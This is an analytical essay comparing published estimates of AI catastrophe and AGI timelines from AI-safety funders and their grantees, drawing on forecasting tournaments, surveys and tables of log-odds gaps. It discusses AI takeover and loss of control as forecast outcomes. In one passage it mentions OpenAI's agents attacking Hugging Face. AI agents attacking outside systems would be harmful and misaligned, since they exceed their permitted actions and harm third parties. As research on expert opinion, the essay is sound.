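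Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy didn't fund the tournament specifically, but recommended two grants to the institute in December 2022, worth $6.3 million over three years, for future research. Open Philanthropy later gave the tournament a prize as well. Participants had stopped updating their forecasts by the end of October 2022, before Open Philanthropy recommended the grants, but the institute was a grantee by the time it published the forecasts in 2023.

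The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed would persuade each other. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with incentives for participants to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. One question asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median answers were as follows.

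| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Log-odds gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 3.6 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 2.0 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 1.8 |

The experts were more worried at every date, though the two groups disagreed less about 2100 than about 2030. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

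The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at about 1%, and the experts put it at about 6%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* compares these estimates with Toby Ord's one in six, and finds Ord 16 times as worried as the superforecasters and 2.5 times as worried as the experts. This overstates the difference, because Ord's figure covers a longer period and includes outcomes other than extinction. Participants considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, but the typical superforecaster's estimate for extinction from AI must still have been under about 1%.

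In these figures, people who study AI risk for a living gave much higher estimates than careful outsiders. The figures don't measure a gap between a funder and its grantees, because the results don't identify anyone by source of income. The experts' higher estimates could arise because experts exaggerate, because worried people become experts, or because experts understand the danger better.

Recruitment makes it harder to separate the first of these from the second. Psychologist Philip Tetlock's research team advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, where concern about AI is common. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* asked interested readers to start by answering questions about their views on existential risk. The expert medians therefore reflect the views of experts who applied and were accepted, who may differ from AI researchers in general.

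The two sides also may not have tried very hard to persuade each other. One participant, replying to Carlsmith, denied that most superforecasters in the tournament had engaged deeply with the arguments and said there was barely any arguing in their own subgroup. If that was typical, the lack of movement in the estimates is less surprising, and the superforecasters' low numbers are closer to first impressions than one would expect from the tournament's design.

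### What the institute found later

The Forecasting Research Institute next recruited a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed about AI and gave them more time to discuss the reasons together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Everyone in the concerned group was an expert in a relevant field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The gap is 5.3 in log-odds, but the institute picked people for their disagreement, so its size doesn't show how divided any wider population is.

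Different evidence would have changed each side's mind. The concerned group's most important uncertainties were about alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' were about the development of lethal technologies and whether anyone would demonstrate AI seeking power in harmful ways. In many cases, settling one group's main uncertainty wouldn't have persuaded the other. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities mattered little to either group, though people often argue about them. The Forecasting Research Institute also found substantial evidence that the groups disagreed less when they looked further ahead, which fits the pattern in the tournament.

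That finding matters for comparisons between funders and grantees. If one side expects a catastrophe within decades and the other expects it over centuries, a question that stops at 2070 or 2100 will overstate their disagreement about the danger itself. Expecting a later catastrophe may partly explain why the superforecasters' estimate, given AGI, rises from 1% by 2070 to 6% by 2200.

In a third study, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's forecasts against the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by then. It found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters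 had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

The results don't show that the experts are also right about catastrophe. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as green hydrogen and carbon capture, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy on these questions barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risk, and many individuals did worse than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The errors on AI do count against the superforecasters' expectation of slow progress, and that expectation may have lowered their estimates for early dates. But Carlsmith's superforecasters already thought APS systems were more likely by 2070 than he did, so faster progress alone wouldn't close the gap between their estimates and his. Most of that gap came from what they expected people to do after the first serious accidents,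 which no question resolved so far tests.

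## Grantees' public statements beside their funders' figures

Survey respondents all answer the same question, but the public learns most grantees' views on AI risk from interviews, essays and newspaper profiles. In these, the speaker chooses which event to talk about, often gives no deadline, and may have changed jobs by the time others quote the number. A careless choice among one person's remarks can make them look far more or less worried than their funder, so it helps to set the rules for choosing remarks before looking at the numbers.

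### Who counts as a grantee

A reader should first find the grant in the funder's own records and note its date and amount, to avoid mistaking a looser tie for a grant. In December 2023, for example, Jaan Tallinn sat on the board of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit directed by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, according to Tallinn's biography on a Singapore government website. His board seat doesn't show that he funded CAIS. *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025), a profile of Hendrycks, reports that critics point to his $6.6 million in funding from effective altruism organisations. A reader can't tell from this combined total which funder's estimate to use, or whether the money came before Hendrycks gave his own estimate. Until someone confirms a grant, pairing CAIS with Tallinn is provisional. Absence from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's page doesn't rule out a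 grant, since about half of Tallinn's giving never appears there.

The next step is to note the other funders and, where the accounts show it, each one's share of the budget. This avoids comparing an organisation's staff with a funder who provides very little of its money, as Open Philanthropy did for OpenAI. MIRI has had money from both Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, so its staff's statements need to be compared with both funders' estimates. Hendrycks has also advised Elon Musk's company xAI, which ties him to a third person with a published estimate.

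Each statement must be matched to the job the speaker held when they made it. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a page of quotations titled *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. It quotes Daniel Kokotajlo putting "AI doom" at 70% in 2023 and describes him as executive director of the AI Futures Project. He worked at OpenAI when he gave that figure, and founded the AI Futures Project only after leaving in April 2024. The same page gives Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates under the title he later held at the US AI Safety Institute, though he was running the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he had founded, when he made them.

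Some people have two affiliations. Victoria Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which Musk and Vitalik Buterin have funded, but she works at Google DeepMind. In 2023 she put her chance of dying from AI before 2100 at about 20%. That is close to Musk's and Buterin's estimates, but her salary comes from DeepMind, so her estimate would be a poor test of how donors affect the people they fund.

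### Which statements count

The figure should come from the person's own dated words, because retellings often change which event it refers to. In March 2026, gentic.news' AI-generated article *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo Puts 70% Probability on AI-Caused Human Extinction* (2026) said that Kokotajlo predicted extinction by 2029. When he gave a 70% figure on the podcast The Diary of a CEO that July, he meant a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control. *Don't misread what the 70% means* (Hamamoto, 2026) notes that he corrected himself during the interview to say that extinction was only one possibility. The episode's title included the 70% figure without that correction.

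A statement should carry the date when the person spoke, which may be well before publication. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, appeared on 16 October 2025. In it he calls his book forthcoming, and the book came out on 16 September, so the conversation took place at least a month before it was published. A month rarely matters, but it can if an event changes the person's view in that time. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how its author, who works for an AI safety organisation, abandoned an estimate of 5% to 15% after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The author now considers serious loss of control the default path but thinks society will more likely than not leave it, and gives no new number.

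The conditions attached to an estimate matter as much as its date. *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table compiled by the research group AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, lists two figures from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. In 2020 he put the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 5%. In 2021 he put the chance of extinction at 33% to 70% if nobody tried to address the problem. The second figure is 2.2 to 3.8 higher in log-odds, so quoting the wrong one would by itself create a "far" gap.

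Subtracting a stated chance of success from 100% can also overstate the chance of catastrophe. Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours in September 2025, reports that he gave humanity roughly 25% to 30% odds of reaching a good future with international coordination and democratic control over AI's values. The remaining 70% to 75% would include any future that falls short of his description without being a catastrophe.

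Each figure is also one person's estimate, even when several people publish together. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote *AI 2027* with two others. Published in April 2025, it describes a scenario in which companies automate AI research and soon build superintelligence. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humanity could no longer stop will want to eliminate it. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that they permanently curtail human potential in some other way, or that something else goes wrong first, such as a nuclear war. His total is 20% + 80% × 30%, or 44%, assuming AI gets that far. Kokotajlo's 70% is 1.1 higher in log-odds. Calling either number "the *AI 2027* estimate" would hide this difference, which is larger than many gaps between grantees and funders.

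The record should include people who decline to give a number, since dropping them would leave only those who are comfortable with percentages. Asked whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, Soares told Clearer Thinking that building it anytime soon with anything like modern methods would be "a death sentence". He gave no percentage of his own, though he called other people's 25% to 50% low. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies objects to all single p(doom) figures, because a person might give a high one believing either that the world can't prevent a catastrophe or that it can but won't. Readers who mistake the second belief for the first may stop trying to prevent an avoidable disaster. Tallinn also declined to give a number in April 2026, for fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy, so he and the leaders of a group he has funded agree about publishing estimates.

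### Why p(doom) lists are unreliable

Public lists are useful for finding statements but are poor evidence of what someone believes. AI Impacts warns that its page, last edited in December 2023, is an incomplete early draft that may contain errors. It describes the entries as glimpses of people's thinking at one moment, and many of those people called their numbers quick or unstable.

The page lists forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate of existential risk across several scenarios as 22%, citing a Slack channel and a private conversation that readers can't check. It also reproduces an earlier breakdown, in which the scenarios involving AI add up to about 25%. Unaligned AI accounts for 14 points of that. The rest comes from people seizing power through AI, and from a future in which AI is broadly aligned but humanity abuses animals or digital minds. Only 1.2 points involve human extinction.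 In a list with one column for p(doom), 25%, 14% or 1.2% could each appear as his estimate.

Rankings of risk estimates can also mislead when someone gives a range. In 2023, Jan Leike, who now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, accepted an interviewer's guess of "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent." PauseAI's ranking puts him beside Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, who called the danger a coin toss. This makes them look equally worried, although Leike had said only that he was very unsure.

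Holden Karnofsky's entry on the same list describes him as co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which doesn't show whether he worked there when he gave his estimate, so the entry can't serve as a funder figure. Another entry, for "AI Safety Researchers", is the mean estimate of 44 people surveyed in 2021. Rob Bensinger's survey, which matches that size and date, included Open Philanthropy staff, so the average probably mixes estimates from the funder and its grantees.

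Sources can give different estimates for the same person. Axios has put Dario Amodei's estimate at 10% to 25% in one article and 25% in another, while Soares remembered it as 5% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is usually given as 10% to 20%, but the book's website quotes him in 2024 putting the existential threat at more than 50%. Soares says Hinton lowers his personal figure partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. If so, the two numbers are his view before and after adjusting for other people's opinions, and anyone listing only one should specify which it is.

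Small errors near 100% are large in log-odds. Hinton once gave Yudkowsky's confidence as 99.999%, and the book's website corrected him, calling that "an insane degree of confidence". A New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, reprinted in DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, puts his confidence at 99.5%. The two figures differ by about half a percentage point but by 6.2 in log-odds, more than the distance between 5% and 95%.

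Lists also favour people with something alarming to say. A forum user called bardoonii built a tool for searching podcast statements about p(doom). The user asked for help finding guests who put the risk under 5% or reject the question, and called their absence a real gap. Bardoonii also admitted that it was sloppy to describe the philosopher William MacAskill's estimate as "among the lowest in serious circles".

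### MIRI

In August 2025 Soares put the probability of human extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), which cites The Times. That condition excludes his main hope, that governments will agree to stop developing superintelligence, so his overall estimate should be lower than 95%, but he doesn't say by how much.

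Two other remarks give a rough minimum for it. When Clearer Thinking asked whether he feared that AI would kill him and everyone he loves, he answered, "I expect it to." In RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025), he calls it a good bet that someone born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. Most children who live long enough finish, so this implies that the chance of such a death by the mid-2040s is nearly 50% or more. The top of Tallinn's range is 50%, and that range covers the whole century.

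Soares's answers as a reviewer of Joe Carlsmith's report allow a firmer comparison. He put the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 77%, and the chance that such systems would be possible by then at 85%. Dividing the first by the second gives a chance of more than 90% if the systems are possible. In natural log-odds, that is at least 2.2 above the top of the 5% to 50% range from Open Philanthropy's 2023 panel. The match isn't exact, because the panel assumed AGI and its question had no deadline for the catastrophe, but removing Soares's deadline could only raise his figure.

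A journalist recalled that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, put the chance that AI would kill the journalist at 99.5%. The estimate has no deadline except the journalist's lifespan. If Yudkowsky meant that everyone would die, as he usually does, the gap from the upper end of either funder's range is 5.3. If the journalist misremembered and the figure was 95%, the gap would still be 2.9.

### The Center for AI Safety and the AI Futures Project

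Hendrycks wrote in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Those two estimates differ by at least 2.8 in log-odds, more than the threshold for a "far" gap. The 2023 figure seems to be the latest he has given. If he meant an existential catastrophe this century, it was at least 1.4 in log-odds above the top of Tallinn's range. But he didn't define doom in the statement, and he may well have changed his estimate again since, given how much it had just risen.

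Kokotajlo has given more recent figures, and they depend heavily on what governments do. In July 2026 his group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview recorded later that month, he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments follow the plan. His group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

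These numbers can be combined with his 70% if "total catastrophe" and the catastrophe he described on The Diary of a CEO are roughly the same event. With *q* for the chance of Plan A, his estimate for a world without it is:

(70% − *q* × 15%) ÷ (1 − *q*)

This gives 73% if *q* is 5% and 84% if *q* is 20%. Both fit his remark to Rodriguez and Cox that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on humanity. Quoting only the 15% would place him well inside the panel's range, and slightly more than 1 below Tallinn's.

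Kokotajlo's 70% has no deadline, but he expects the outcome soon. According to Hamamoto, he said that AI's future would probably be settled, one way or another, before his six-year-old daughter is old enough to work. The missing deadline therefore makes little difference when comparing his figure with Tallinn's estimate for the century. Kokotajlo's figure is 0.85 above the top of Tallinn's range, which counts as near.

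Lifland's position is less clear. In 2022, before the AI Futures Project existed, he put the chance of misaligned AI takeover this century at 35%. That is inside Tallinn's range, but it isn't a statement from the project's staff. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), which discusses whether misaligned AI would kill people, is the natural source for his current view.

### Moderate and low estimates

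Redwood Research recently received a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and the estimates of its leader, Buck Shlegeris, have stayed within the old panel's range. AI Impacts records him at 50% for AI-induced existential risk in 2020 and 25% for an "AI coup" in 2023. In 2026 he put AI takeover within ten years at 35%, which converts to at most 9% for extinction over the same period. Because the panel assumed AGI by 2070 and set no deadline for the catastrophe, his answer to its question would probably be higher than 35%. The gap would still count as near unless that answer exceeded 73%.

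In 2022, Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, estimated a 7% chance that AI would destroy the world. In 2023 she estimated a 19% chance of a bad future in which AI agents with bad goals control cognitive labour. The second event is broader, so she may not have become more worried. Her 19% is within the panel's range and 0.74 below the bottom of Tallinn's range.

In 2023, Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period, from any cause. All three estimates lie inside the panel's range. Axios reported in September 2026 that he had joined OpenAI's board. He wrote at the time that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, but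 he did not give a probability.

The gap between a person's estimates for extinction and loss of control can be much wider than Christiano's. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* describes an anonymous professor on the alignment team of a major AI company who gives a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity. Compared with a funder's estimate of 50%, the professor's would be 1.1 lower in natural log-odds for extinction and 1.7 higher for disempowerment.

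The lowest usable figures come from academic groups that Open Philanthropy had funded by the end of 2017. Shah gave his 5% in 2020, when he was a doctoral student at CHAI in Berkeley. This matches Carlsmith's estimate a year later and the bottom of the panel's range. Ben Garfinkel, at FHI in Oxford, gave Carlsmith's argument an overall probability of 0.4% by 2070. Dividing that by the 30% chance he gave of the dangerous systems becoming possible yields about 1.3%, which is 1.4 percentage points below the panel's lowest answer.

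METR has no figure to compare with its funders' figures. Neither AI Impacts nor PauseAI lists anyone as a member of METR's staff. Ajeya Cotra works at METR now, but she made her well-known claim about AI takeover while at Open Philanthropy.

In the table, "unconfirmed" means a reader still needs to find the grant in the funder's records. "Panel" is the Open Philanthropy panel, whose question assumed AGI by 2070. Gaps are measured in log-odds from the nearer end of the funder's range.

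| Person and organisation | Date | Event, period and condition | Figure | Funder's figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, MIRI | By September 2025 | AI kills the person he is talking to, no deadline | 99.5% | Tallinn, 33% to 50% | +5.3, rough |
| Soares, MIRI | August 2025 | Human extinction if current trends continue, no deadline | At least 95% | Tallinn, 33% to 50% | Not comparable: assumes no change of course |
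| Soares, MIRI | 2021 | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, if such systems are possible by then | More than 90%, converted | Panel, 5% to 50% | At least +2.2 |
| Hendrycks, CAIS | 2023 | p(doom), undefined | More than 80% | Tallinn, 33% to 50% (unconfirmed) | Not comparable: no event or period |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | July 2026 | Catastrophe in which AI takes control, no deadline | 70% | Tallinn, 33% to 50% (unconfirmed) | +0.85, rough |
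| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | July 2026 | Total catastrophe if governments follow Plan A | 15% | Tallinn, 33% to 50% (unconfirmed) | Not comparable: assumes Plan A |
| Lifland, before the AI Futures Project | 2022 | Misaligned takeover this century | 35% | Tallinn, 33% to 50% | Not a grantee figure |
| Christiano, ARC | 2023 | Humanity's future irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | Panel, 5% to 50% (unconfirmed) | 0, rough |
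| Shlegeris, Redwood Research | 2026 | AI takeover within ten years | 35% | Panel, 5% to 50% | 0, rough |
| Grace, AI Impacts | 2023 | Bad future because AI agents with bad goals control cognitive labour, no deadline | 19% | Panel, 5% to 50% (unconfirmed) | 0, rough |
| Shah, CHAI | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI, no deadline | 5% | Panel, 5% to 50% | 0, rough |
| Garfinkel, FHI | 2021 | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, if such systems are possible by then | 1.3%, converted | Panel, 5% to 50% | −1.4 |
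| METR staff | – | – | None | Both | – |

### The 2026 summit survey

The estimates from named individuals come from people whose views attracted attention, so a survey from February 2026 gives a better idea of how opinion in the field is spread. The Centre for Effective Altruism asked attendees of its 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in existential risk work, for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers.

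| Measure | Answer |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% |
| Lower quartile | 14% |
| Median | 25% |
| Mean | 34% |
| Upper quartile | 50% |
| Highest | 95% |

The most common answers were between 20% and 29%. Nine people, or 15%, answered 70% or more, which pulled the mean above the median.

The question didn't mention AI, so the answers cover every cause. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause and was mostly worried about the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Tallinn's estimate is the most comparable funder figure, because it covers the same century and may also include every cause. The median answer was close to his range, at 0.39 below the bottom of it.

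Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no present-day humans left. Some of the spread in estimates, from 5% to 95%, therefore comes from the wording.

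A critic who commented on the results objected that the organisers had selected attendees heavily for one cluster of views. He associated this cluster with effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford, and guessed that it represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also complained of an echo chamber in which the organisers chose people partly because they agreed with the cluster, told them to read memos by its prominent members, polled them, and presented the answers as what the field's leaders think.

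The organiser accepted that an event about existential risk would select for such views but thought the critic had overstated the effect of the memos. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and the organiser thought many people had probably answered the survey before reading them, but did not have full data to confirm this. The memos mattered more for the survey's other questions, on how to divide money between causes. Several memos argued for more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, and respondents strongly favoured that. It is less obvious that a week or two of reading would change someone's estimate of the total risk.

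A second critic thought the organiser had missed the point, because other clusters also care about existential risk. He named five, those around MIRI, PauseAI, Anthropic, academic machine learning, and research on interactions among many AI systems and institutions. An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The critic replied that he cared more about whether the organisers had invited each cluster's sharpest opponents of the consensus, and named Yudkowsky and Hendrycks among his examples.

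The objection is sound, but it doesn't show whether the survey's median is too high or too low. More people from MIRI or PauseAI would probably have raised it, while more academics might have lowered it, since PauseAI gives medians of 5% to 10% from a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers. The published results also don't identify respondents or their funders, and some respondents may have worked for a funder. The survey describes one influential, partly grant-funded part of the field, but it can't measure a gap between grantees and funders.

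### Near, above and below

The cut-offs for "near" and "far" look like this as ordinary percentages:

| Benchmark | Far below | Near | Far above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, 33% to 50% | Under 6% | 15% to 73% | Over 88% |
| Open Philanthropy panel, 5% to 50% | Under 0.7% | 2% to 73% | Over 88% |

Most individuals with usable figures gave estimates close to their funders'. Those from Shlegeris, Christiano, Grace and Shah fall inside the panel's range, although the grants linking Christiano and Grace to a funder are still unconfirmed. Kokotajlo's overall figure is also close, even though he is known as one of the field's gloomiest forecasters. Because the panel's range is so wide, this closeness is weak evidence that any of them has adjusted to a funder's opinion.

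Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk far higher than both of their funders do, and no one else in the table clearly puts it far higher than a funder does. Soares's 2021 answers are the best evidence, because he answered nearly the same question as Carlsmith. MIRI's answers to Bensinger's survey from the same year are also consistent with the gap. Hendrycks may also put the risk far higher than Tallinn does, but his "more than 80%" starts between the two cut-offs and could mean 81% or 95%.

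Garfinkel is the only grantee below his funder's range, by a moderate amount. Low figures are scarce partly because of who publishes their estimates. The employee who held a 5% to 15% view before the Hugging Face attack disclosed it only after abandoning it. The panel's range also starts so low that a grantee would have to put the risk under 0.7% to count as far below it, and someone with an estimate that low is unlikely to be running an AI safety organisation.

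The choice of funder matters much more for low estimates than for high ones. Tallinn's range and the panel's both end at 50%, so Kokotajlo's gap is 0.85 from either, and confirming the AI Futures Project's grants wouldn't change it. A 5% estimate like Shah's is at the edge of the panel's range but 2.2 below Tallinn's, so it would count as agreement with the panel but as "far" from Tallinn.

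## Comparing dates for advanced AI

Funders and grantees have also published dates by which they expect advanced AI. Readers can partly check these dates in advance against measured AI progress, but the dates become outdated much faster than estimates of catastrophe. The most useful funder figure is from March 2023, when Open Philanthropy's contest panel put the chance of AGI by 1 January 2043 at between about 10% and about 45%. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. The two forecasts are hard to compare directly because they are about different events and were made more than three years apart.

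### Six milestones

| Milestone | Who used it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Karnofsky and Cotra | AI that could match or surpass human intelligence and dramatically change the course of civilisation |
| AGI, in the 2023 contest | Open Philanthropy's panel | AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less |
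| AGI, in the Summit survey | Attendees in February 2026 | AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
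| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The wording for transformative AI is from the list of staff writings that Open Philanthropy published in 2024.

The same person can give different dates for these milestones. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 for the Automated Coder and about the end of 2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The Summit survey's definition is harder to meet in one respect, because it includes manual jobs such as construction and cutting hair. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work.

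The forecasts also differ in whether they allow for a deliberate slowdown. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project decided that its dates would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its forecasters hadn't settled the question, and some had been assuming the opposite of what their published notes implied. A forecaster who expects governments to intervene could agree with the project about the technology and still publish a later date.

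### The funders' dates

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2016 that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. At the time Open Philanthropy was just starting to fund AI safety, and his argument was part of the case for doing so.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report replaced that lower limit with a full forecast. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model, using "biological anchors", comparisons with quantities such as the computation done by a human brain. She then estimated when a leading company or government could afford enough of it, as better algorithms reduced the amount needed, chips became cheaper and budgets grew. Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she revised it to about 2040.

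Cotra's method leaves the user a lot of freedom. Another forecaster recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each assumption to match their own views, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic suspected that the forecaster had started with an intuition about the date and chosen assumptions to fit it. The forecaster replied that working with the model had changed their intuition.

In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave AGI a 20% chance by 2043, which is inside the range that Open Philanthropy reported for its panel six months later. Cotra's 2022 median of 2040 for transformative AI implies at least a 50% chance by 2043, slightly above the panel's highest answer for AGI, 45%. The difference is small and the milestones aren't identical, but her median shouldn't be quoted as the typical view of the funder's staff. Her estimate was also at least 1.4 in log-odds above the Future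 Fund's, so people at two funders that shared many grantees and ideas disagreed by more than the cut-off for "near".

Funders have published few newer dates for advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's 2024 list doesn't include one. Jaan Tallinn said in April 2026 that he expected advanced AI in "years, not decades", which is sooner than the median date in Cotra's 2020 forecast but could mean either 2028 or 2035.

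Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are more precise. She gave near-full automation of AI research and development (R&D) a 10% chance, and AI that outperforms top human experts a 5% chance. She made these forecasts around the time she moved from Coefficient to METR, so they could count as either funder or grantee figures.

### The grantees' dates

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed series of dates, though the grants linking it to Tallinn are still unconfirmed. Eli Lifland recalled on AXRP that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started writing its scenario. By the time Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, their medians were somewhat later, though they considered 2027 the most likely single year. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

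| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

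The medians do not show how uncertain each forecaster was. A chart in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, puts Lifland's 10th percentile for the Automated Coder at June 2027 and his 90th at October 2070. Kokotajlo's equivalent range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030.

The simplest of their models shows how such a date comes about. It starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19:

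log₂(19) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028, counting from August 2026. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors calculated from surveys of Anthropic's employees, would give November 2027. This six-week difference in doubling time therefore moves the forecast by half a year.

In the latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

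Other funded groups have given later dates. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of full AI R&D automation before 2028 because 2025 had brought no unusually fast progress. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, also from Redwood, puts the chance of what Anthropic calls "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6%. A commenter on the April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, apparently Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, gave a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI R&D and a 25% chance by mid-2028. After more careful thought, the commenter moved slightly later and said these views weren't very stable.

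Robert Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, which is also a grantee. In July 2026, he said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the year's evidence had brought his AGI timeline forward by about a year. He would be shocked by fully automated AI R&D in 2026, could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. He still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s.

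The February 2026 Summit survey is broader, but it probably underrepresents people who expect AGI to take many decades, since they are less likely to choose a career in existential risk.

| Answer | Year by which AGI is 25% likely | Year by which AGI is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 2026 | 2027 |
| Middle half of answers | 2028 to 2031 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Median | 2030 | 2033 |
| Latest | 2040 | 2045 |

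Only 22% of respondents thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2030, but 73% thought it was at least that likely by 2035. These dates weren't clearly later than the AI Futures Project's at the time. Leaving out manual jobs might make the survey's median earlier, between 2030 and 2032. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

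### Comparing statements from the same year

In 2022 Rob Bensinger reported that Cotra, the funder's best-known forecaster, had a median for AGI of 18 years away (about 2040), and that one of his colleagues at MIRI, the grantee, had a median of 14 years away (about 2036). He thought the two camps were very close, though many individuals had medians outside those years.

The second pair uses Cotra's forecasts for 2026. Her 5% for AI that outperforms top experts is only 0.2 in log-odds below Redwood's 6% for powerful AI by early 2027, although "powerful AI" may be a somewhat different milestone. Her 10% for near-full automation of AI R&D is surprisingly high compared with the AI Futures Project's dates. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave the same probability of reaching the Automated Coder, which should be an easier milestone, by January 2027. At least for the very near future, Cotra, who had recently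 left the funder, was no more cautious than the most aggressive forecaster in the table above.

The panel's answers from 2023 shouldn't be compared with grantees' dates from 2026. Suppose a funder employee gave the panel's highest answer, a 45% chance of AGI by 2043, and a grantee agreed with her. Both then read the same evidence and still agreed in February 2026, when they held the Summit survey's median views of 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2033. Under those views, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived falls by a third between 2030 and 2033. If it kept falling at that rate, AGI would be 87% likely by 2043, and at half that rate it would be 75% likely.

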